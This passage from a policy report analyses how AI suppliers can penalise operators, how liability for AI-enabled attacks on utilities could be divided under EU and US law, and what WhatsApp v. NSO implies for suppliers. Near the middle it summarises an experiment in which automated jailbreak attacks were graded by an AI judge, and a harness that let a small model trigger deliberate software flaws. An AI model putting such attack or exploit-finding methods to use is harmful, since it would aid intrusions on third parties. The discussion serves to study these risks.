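Microsoft nevertheless had reasons to cut off supply. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) says Microsoft found that its Israeli subsidiary's activities exposed the company to possible prosecution in Europe. Activists and shareholders were also pressing it to act. A supplier with no such exposure might have kept the customer.

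The case also shows how a supplier's staff can have divided interests. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, Microsoft examined whether its Israeli office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used the company's systems. The office's head left in 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reported that the final review confirmed the earlier findings, and that Microsoft would check deals with security agencies more strictly and set up an anonymous reporting channel. But the review couldn't establish what data the ministry had stored, because nobody had examined it.

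A cut-off can also affect people outside the dispute. The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reported in October 2026 that the restrictions were complicating an American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023, because the case relied on six recordings that prosecutors needed to authenticate. A supplier could avoid such problems by giving a court or another neutral party a sealed copy of the records before closing an account. Leaving the files with the operator would be simpler but would also let the operator carry on elsewhere.

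### Losing access without breaking the rules

Operators can also lose a tool through no fault of their own. In August 2026, security researchers vetted by OpenAI lost their access by mistake. Utilities had lost Anthropic's top models in June under a US government order.

Such losses weaken the reward for good conduct, because an operator that expects to lose the tool anyway has less to lose by cheating. In the worked example, if an operator that complies still has a 20 percent chance of losing supply, its expected loss from cheating falls from 15 to 12. If that chance rises above a third, the operator has no reason to comply. Suppliers can correct their own mistakes quickly and tell the operator that it isn't under suspicion. They can do much less about a government order, though they can keep an older model available if the order allows it.

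Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the alternative to closed models in this market. The best are a few months behind the best closed models. Suppose that lead is worth 2 a month to an operator that plans a year ahead. The operator would then lose 24 if it were cut off from the closed model. With a 25 percent chance of detection, its expected loss from cheating is only 6, which is less than a gain of 10.

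The supplier can raise the stake by offering benefits that nobody can download, such as engineers' help or early warning of new flaws. If these are worth another 2 a month, the stake doubles to 48 and the expected loss rises to 12, so the operator complies. This works only with operators that value the benefits. A criminal who wants a model to write exploits will care little about support, and may prefer the open model because no supplier is watching.

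### Rewards for operators that don't use the tool

Threatening to cut off an operator that isn't using the tool has little effect, because the operator has little to lose. Suppose repairing a flaw costs a utility 8 in staff time but benefits it by only 3, since customers and neighbouring towns would bear much of the damage from an attack. The utility then needs a reward of at least 5 to make the repair. If the supplier can confirm only half of all repairs, the reward must be at least 10, because the utility will collect it only half the time.

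This differs from the inducements Ladwig criticises because the supplier gives the reward only after confirming the result. The reward could be money, priority support or access to a newer model. Biddle often recommends reducing aid to an underperforming ally, but neither a reduction nor a reward would help a utility that lacks the staff to make the repair.

### From warning to revocation

A supplier could set out its penalties in advance, with a way to appeal against each one. The time limits below are only suggestions.

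| Step | Grounds | What the operator loses | How it can recover or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A minor breach, or an alert it hasn't explained | Nothing yet | It has 14 days to fix the problem or explain it. |
| Restriction | A missed deadline or a repeated minor breach | The riskiest functions, or access for the team involved | Access returns once it proves that it has fixed the problem. |
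| Suspension | Strong evidence of serious misuse, or a stolen key still in use | The affected accounts, or all access if the supplier can't isolate them | Somebody who didn't make the decision reviews it within two days. |
| Revocation | Deliberate serious misuse, or repeated suspensions for the operator's own breaches | All access, with a chance to reapply after a year | An outside arbitrator hears the appeal. |

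Each notice should state which term the operator broke, what evidence the supplier can share, and what the operator must do by when. This follows Ladwig's advice about measurable demands and strengthens both the threat and the promise. The supplier should also start by cutting off only the smallest part of the service needed to stop the breach, as the Americans did with individual Korean units. The operator has more reason to believe a narrow threat because the supplier loses less by carrying it out.

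Under this procedure, a first minor breach has almost no consequences for the operator. Such leniency would be a mistake for dangerous acts. The supplier should immediately suspend an operator that uses the model to attack somebody else's plant. It should also suspend access immediately if a key is stolen, then replace the key and restore access as soon as the operator has secured its systems.

Suspending first and reviewing quickly limits the harm from false alarms. In the earlier example, software flagged 65 customers and was wrong about 49 of them. Those 49 honest customers would lose 98 days of access in total under a two-day suspension, whereas under revocation each would lose the tool for at least a year. Two days could still be disastrous for a utility under attack, so the supplier should let it keep a more restricted model during the review, unless the attacker is using that access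 too.

The supplier should also face a consequence for missing its own deadline. For instance, if it hasn't reviewed a suspension after two days, it might have to restore access at a lower tier unless a senior manager signs a written reason for refusing. The supplier could also publish how many suspensions it imposed and how many it reversed on appeal. Operators could then judge how likely the supplier is to punish a breach and how likely they are to lose access by mistake.

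## Assigning legal duties and liability for harm

Cutting off an operator's access doesn't compensate the people it has already harmed. If a thief uses a water utility's stolen key to attack plants in other towns, those towns will want compensation. The thief probably can't be found, so courts and legislators have to decide whether the utility, the AI company or the victims bear the loss. Their decision also affects how careful the utility and the company are beforehand.

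### Giving both parties a reason to be careful

Economists judge liability rules largely by whether each party has reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost. Courts sometimes reason similarly. In 1932 an American court found a tugboat at fault for carrying no working radio receiver, although most tugs then had none. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost.

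Suppose a stolen key would cause harm of 100 in other towns, and the chance of this is 15 percent if nobody takes precautions. The supplier can spend 3 on a check for unusual logins, which cuts the chance by 5 percentage points. The utility can spend 2 on storing its keys properly, which cuts it by 6 points. On average, the login check prevents harm of 5 and proper storage prevents harm of 6, so both are worth the money.

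| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Average harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Supplier's only | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Utility's only | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Now suppose the law holds the utility alone strictly liable, meaning it must pay for any harm, however careful it was. A utility with assets of 100 or more would store its keys properly, because doing so costs 2 and saves it 6. But a utility with assets of only 30 can't lose more than 30, so it wouldn't take the precaution, which would save it only 6 percent of that, or 1.8. The supplier never pays, so it wouldn't take its precaution either.

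In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant too poor to pay for the harm has too little reason to prevent it. He also showed that the problem is milder under negligence, where a party pays only if it skipped a precaution it should have taken. If the supplier is careful, a careless utility faces a 10 percent chance of losing 30, an average loss of 3. Storing its keys properly costs only 2 and frees it from all liability, so it does so. The supplier is careful for the same reason, since skipping its precaution would expose it to an average loss of 9.

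Negligence works this well only if courts can tell who was careless. If courts caught only half of careless utilities, carelessness would cost the utility 1.5 on average, and it would go back to leaving its keys unsecured. Victims also get no compensation if an attack succeeds even though both parties were careful.

### Joint liability, insurance and indemnities

Under joint liability, victims can collect the full amount from either party. They would get 30 from the utility and the other 70 from the supplier. Taking its precaution then saves the supplier 5 percent of 70, or 3.5, which is more than the precaution costs. The utility still pays 30, as before, so it still skips its own precaution.

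But the supplier now has a reason to want the utility to store its keys properly, because that would save the supplier 4.2. The supplier could make proper storage a condition of access, or offer a discount worth slightly more than 0.2, the utility's net loss from taking the precaution. Either approach helps only if the supplier can check how the utility stores its keys.

| Rule, when the utility has assets of 30 | Supplier careful? | Utility careful? | Total cost | What victims recover after an attack |
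|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility strictly liable | No | No | 15 | 30 |
| Each strictly liable for half | No | No | 15 | 80 |
| Strict joint liability | Yes | No | 13 | 100 |
| Strict joint liability, with storage a condition of access | Yes | Yes | 9 | 100 |
| Negligence, with reliable courts | Yes | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| Utility strictly liable and fully insured, with an insurer that checks | No | Yes | 11 | 100 |

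An equal split works badly because the supplier has no financial reason to take its precaution unless it bears at least 60 of the harm. A legal cap on its liability below 60 would also remove that reason. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents in the United States at the most insurance the industry can get. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping what a company pays does not limit the harm an accident can do.

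Insurance lets the utility pay, but it would have to be compulsory, because a careless utility without insurance loses only 4.5 on average, while a fair premium for full cover would be 15. The insurer also has to charge less to utilities that store their keys properly. If it can't check how keys are stored, careful and careless utilities pay the same premium, and an insured utility has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

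An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's liability. A supplier might ask the utility for one, but a utility with assets of 30 can't pay more than 30, so the promise adds nothing to what the utility already pays under joint liability. An indemnity from a rich operator is more harmful because it would relieve the supplier of the whole loss, leaving the supplier no reason to add the login check.

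All of these rules also depend on somebody tracing the harm to its cause. If victims under joint liability could prove the connection only half the time, the precaution would save the supplier 1.75 instead of 3.5, so the supplier would skip it. Companies rarely volunteer the evidence. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. In half of the cases, their filings didn't mention that type of risk either before or after the incident. The incidents come from public databases, so harms that nobody noticed or reported are missing.

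### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly sets duties in advance and punishes breaches with fines. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, document and test it, design it so that people can oversee it, and report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and alert the provider if it appears dangerous.

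The Act's high-risk uses include safety components in the water supply. An AI model that adjusts the pressure in a utility's pipes would probably qualify. A model that only looks for flaws in the pump software probably wouldn't, because the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't settle a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Department of War.

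Separate rules cover companies that develop general-purpose models such as Claude. These companies must give documentation to firms that build on their models, and developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and keep them secure. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Act itself says relatively little about malicious misuse. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that developers can choose to sign.

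In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

| Rules | Who has the duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Model developers | Since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 |
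| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | For products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026 |

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an operator becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so. A utility that bought a general office assistant and connected it to its pumps would be repurposing it in this way. It would take on the provider's duties, including the testing and documentation that a town utility with one engineer is least able to do. The original provider would have to supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

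This sensibly puts the duty on the party that created the new danger. But the supplier can easily avoid having to help that operator by forbidding all high-risk uses in its terms, even if it expected many operators to ignore the ban.

### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act does not provide compensation for victims, and the EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in early 2025. People harmed by AI therefore rely on national law and the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. A manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, though the victim normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

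The directive is close to strict joint liability. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and a company can't use a contract to escape that claim. A manufacturer still owes the full amount if a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, then sells it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer.

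The directive protects people rather than organisations. If defective software let an intruder poison the water, a resident who fell ill could claim compensation, but the utility couldn't use the directive to recover its lost revenue. It would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary national law.

It is also unclear when a model that helps an attacker is defective. Suppose an attacker uses Claude to write an exploit and damages a plant whose operator has never used Claude. The plant's neighbours might argue that the safeguards were weaker than the public was entitled to expect. Anthropic might answer that no safeguard stops everyone and that the attacker could have used another model. No court has decided such a claim under the new directive.

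Liability may depend on how the court measures safeguards. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two older models each faced 225 automated attacks. Another AI model, acting as judge, decided that 40 percent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 had succeeded, but one of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful instructions. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 61 percent and the researcher's was 46 percent. A court that relied on the AI judge would see two fairly similar products, although on the researcher's reading only one had produced anything dangerous.

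The researcher read each response once and kept no record of individual decisions, so nobody can check the reported rate of zero for Claude. Three automated graders using a published standard put it between 2 and 12 percent and also found that GPT-4o did much worse. An expert witness should therefore have to show the court the outputs as well as the percentage.

### The party that builds the system around the model

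A model becomes more dangerous when somebody connects it to tools, gives it a way to test its ideas, and coordinates several copies. Engineers call the software that does this a harness. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever assembles the harness should have to assess what it and the model can do together, and that European law doesn't clearly require this.

The main experiment used a model with only 1.2 billion parameters and a small program containing nine deliberate flaws. With a harness of pattern-matching tools, prepared test inputs and crash detection, the system found all nine. Without the harness, the model could not trigger any of them, though it pointed to two of the right lines of code. An evaluation that credited the full score to the model alone would greatly overstate its ability.

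The paper gives several reasons why the assembler might escape a provider's legal duties. The assembler may use its harness only internally. Article 25 applies to someone who modifies a high-risk system, and a general-purpose model may not be one. The Commission's guidance treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses no training compute.

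The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the Act counts a company's use of its own system as putting it into service. A firm that builds a harness for its own use and under its own name can therefore be a provider. The larger gap is that a tool for finding software flaws usually isn't high-risk, and a provider of an ordinary system has few duties. So even if the assembler is a provider, the Act doesn't require it to do the assessment the paper calls for.

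The experiment also supports the argument less strongly than its nine-out-of-nine result suggests. The researchers refined the harness against those same nine flaws over five versions, and the result depended almost entirely on conventional tools. It shows that a good harness can make up for a weak model, but provides little evidence of how much a harness adds to a strong one. In more useful research that the paper cites, the same model scored between about 20 and 80 percent on the same set of computer tasks, depending on the harness.

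If harnesses matter that much, the supplier's tests show only the minimum a model can do, since someone with a better harness may get more out of it. The supplier should therefore publish how it tested the model, and the assembler should test the combination. That duty would have been useful in the Irregular incidents, where Anthropic supplied models without filters and Irregular built the networks around them.

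A duty to assess would not stop criminals, as the paper accepts, and it leaves open who should pay when a harness causes harm. An assembler that sells a harness as a product could be liable under the Product Liability Directive, and one that is merely careless could be liable under national law. The assembler may therefore still have to pay for harm, even though it escapes some duties that apply before harm occurs.

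### When rules for one firm make another less careful

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how putting all the duties on the firms that adapt a model for a particular use can make the final product less safe than having no rule. Regulators might find such a rule attractive because those firms know the use best.

In the model's simplest version, a developer first brings a product to some level of safety, and a downstream firm can then raise it further. Safer products earn more. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution quadruples its cost. Suppose the product earns twice its final level of safety and the firms split that equally, although in the paper they bargain over the shares.

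With no rule, each firm adds 0.5, for a final safety level of 1. Each earns 1, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.75. If a regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a level of at least 0.9, the developer can stop spending on safety because it knows the downstream firm will have to reach 0.9 alone. The downstream firm then earns 0.9, spends 0.81 and keeps 0.09, barely more than if it quit. The developer keeps the full 0.9, and the product's safety level falls from 1 to 0.9.

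| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 from the downstream firm | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 from the downstream firm | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 from the developer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the downstream firm | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

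A stricter rule for the downstream firm raises safety, but the developer takes almost all the profit. Rules for both firms achieve the same level of safety and leave both better off than they would be with no rule. Each firm would be willing to do more for safety if it could rely on the other to do more too, and rules for both provide that assurance.

The result assumes that one firm's safety work can replace the other's, which is often false for dangerous AI. For example, a utility can't train Claude to refuse a request, and Anthropic can't lock the utility's server room. If the downstream firm can't meet the standard without the developer's help, it will leave the market, so the developer has a reason to keep helping. The risk that the developer will stop helping is greatest for work that either firm could do, such as testing the model for a particular use.

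In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer says the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. Europe is not currently an example of the case where regulation backfires, because its rules for model developers are in force while most of its rules for high-risk uses have been postponed.

Williams and colleagues reach a similar view about rules for developers, but for a different reason. They expect such rules to be necessary because downstream firms are too numerous and varied for regulators to supervise them all. But a regulator with power only over developers couldn't intervene when a downstream firm bypassed their safeguards, so they would add duties for downstream firms that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

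### American state laws

Among the US state laws that bear on AI liability, three from 2025 divide responsibility in different ways.

California's Senate Bill 53 concentrates on suppliers. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives victims no right to damages and puts no matching duties on operators. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reports.

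California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else was more to blame. If an agent running in a utility's account attacked another town, Anthropic and the utility could each blame the other but not the agent.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act forbids developers and deployers from using AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging crime. It also protects a defendant if another person used the defendant's system in a forbidden way. That is fair to a supplier that couldn't have prevented the misuse, but it treats a supplier that tried to prevent it no better than one that didn't. In the worked example, a supplier with that protection would have no reason under the Act to spend 3 on login checks, although it might still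 face an ordinary negligence claim.

### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

A long American case tested a supplier's claim that its customers were responsible. NSO Group, an Israeli company, supplies governments with Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone and camera. In May 2019, WhatsApp found that NSO had been using a flaw in WhatsApp's calling system to infect phones. The attacks affected about 1,400 devices, and WhatsApp sued that October.

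NSO said that its clients alone operated the system, according to a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also argued that it shared foreign governments' immunity from lawsuits because it worked for them. The federal appeals court in California rejected the immunity claim in November 2021. Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021) quotes Judge Danielle Forrest calling it an "easy case", since licensing a product to governments and supporting it does not make a company part of a state. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023.

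Testimony then undermined NSO's account of who operated Pegasus. In filings reported by The Record, WhatsApp said that a customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install", and that NSO's system did the rest. WhatsApp's description drew on evidence from NSO's own executives. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), based largely on NSO documents disclosed in the case, found that customers and the company had to work together closely and continuously to keep the spyware running.

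In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. According to the court's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), the evidence showed that NSO took WhatsApp's code apart, built a modified version of the app, and used it to install spyware through WhatsApp's servers. When WhatsApp fixed its security, NSO redesigned its software to get round the fixes.

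Hamilton therefore held NSO responsible for its own access to the servers. She didn't have to decide whether NSO was also responsible for its customers' choice of targets, and she kept the targets' identities and occupations out of the damages trial. The case is good authority that a supplier can't avoid liability for its own hacking by blaming its customers, but much weaker authority for holding a supplier liable when a customer misuses a tool that the customer runs.

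The ruling also depended heavily on NSO's conduct in court. NSO failed to hand over Pegasus's source code in a usable form, so Hamilton assumed that it had deliberately used servers in California. She also concluded that it had accepted WhatsApp's terms. Lubin (2025), in *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*, argues that this limits the decision's value as a precedent, because a spyware company that cooperated could still dispute those points.

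Like NSO, an AI company that hosts its model does the work on its own servers after a customer types a request, so it would struggle to argue that it merely sold a tool. But NSO designed Pegasus to break into phones through WhatsApp, whereas Anthropic trains its public models to refuse such work. If a model wrote an exploit despite its safeguards, a court might see a failure of care rather than a deliberate intrusion. An AI company that removed the safeguards for a customer would find it harder to argue that an intrusion was not deliberate.

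### The verdict and what remained of it

On 6 May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation. She thought precedent allowed a higher ratio only for "particularly egregious" conduct, and that courts had seen too few cases of smartphone surveillance to put NSO's conduct in that category. The final judgment came to $4,447,190, according to *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

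The reduced award works out at about $3,200 for each of the 1,400 devices, compared with about $120,000 under the jury's award. Economists often recommend multiplying damages when wrongdoers usually escape. A company that pays for only one attack in ten should then pay ten times the harm, which is what the reduced award amounts to. But NSO designed Pegasus to be undetectable, so its chance of being caught may well have been lower than one in ten. The compensation also covered only WhatsApp's losses, not the harm to the people whose phones were infected.

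The injunction probably matters more to NSO than the money. Hamilton barred it from collecting data through WhatsApp, reverse-engineering the app or opening new accounts, and required it to delete the WhatsApp code it already had. NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business. The injunction excludes NSO's government customers, who weren't parties to the case. But if they depend on NSO to keep Pegasus working, an order against the supplier also limits what they can do.

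People targeted with Pegasus have had less success in court than WhatsApp. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, sued NSO over the hacking of their iPhones. A federal court dismissed the case on 30 September 2026, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* says they intend to appeal. *Judge Axes Salvadoran Journalists' NSO Spying Suit* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the journalists hadn't adequately alleged any wrongful conduct in California. A large company with servers in the state could therefore recover its costs, while people who said the spyware had been used against them couldn't get a court there to consider whether NSO was to blame.

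NSO appealed the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages in November 2025. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal because NSO hadn't made a strong case that it would win, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025). Civil rights groups filed briefs against the appeal in May 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

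Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) said the company had stopped NSO-linked attempts to trick people into clicking malicious links, and had removed test accounts. Hamilton refused WhatsApp's request on 16 October. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that WhatsApp relied on a single investigator, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO. WhatsApp withheld details of his methods because they could help spyware companies avoid detection. Hamilton said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence. The injunction also barred only new accounts, not the use of existing ones, according to Dreid (2026), in *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*.

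Apple dropped its lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 because it feared revealing security information. An AI company that sued an operator for misuse could similarly have to choose between proving its case and keeping its detection methods secret. A court could reduce the problem by appointing an independent expert to examine the methods in private, but the defendant would need some way to challenge the expert's conclusions.
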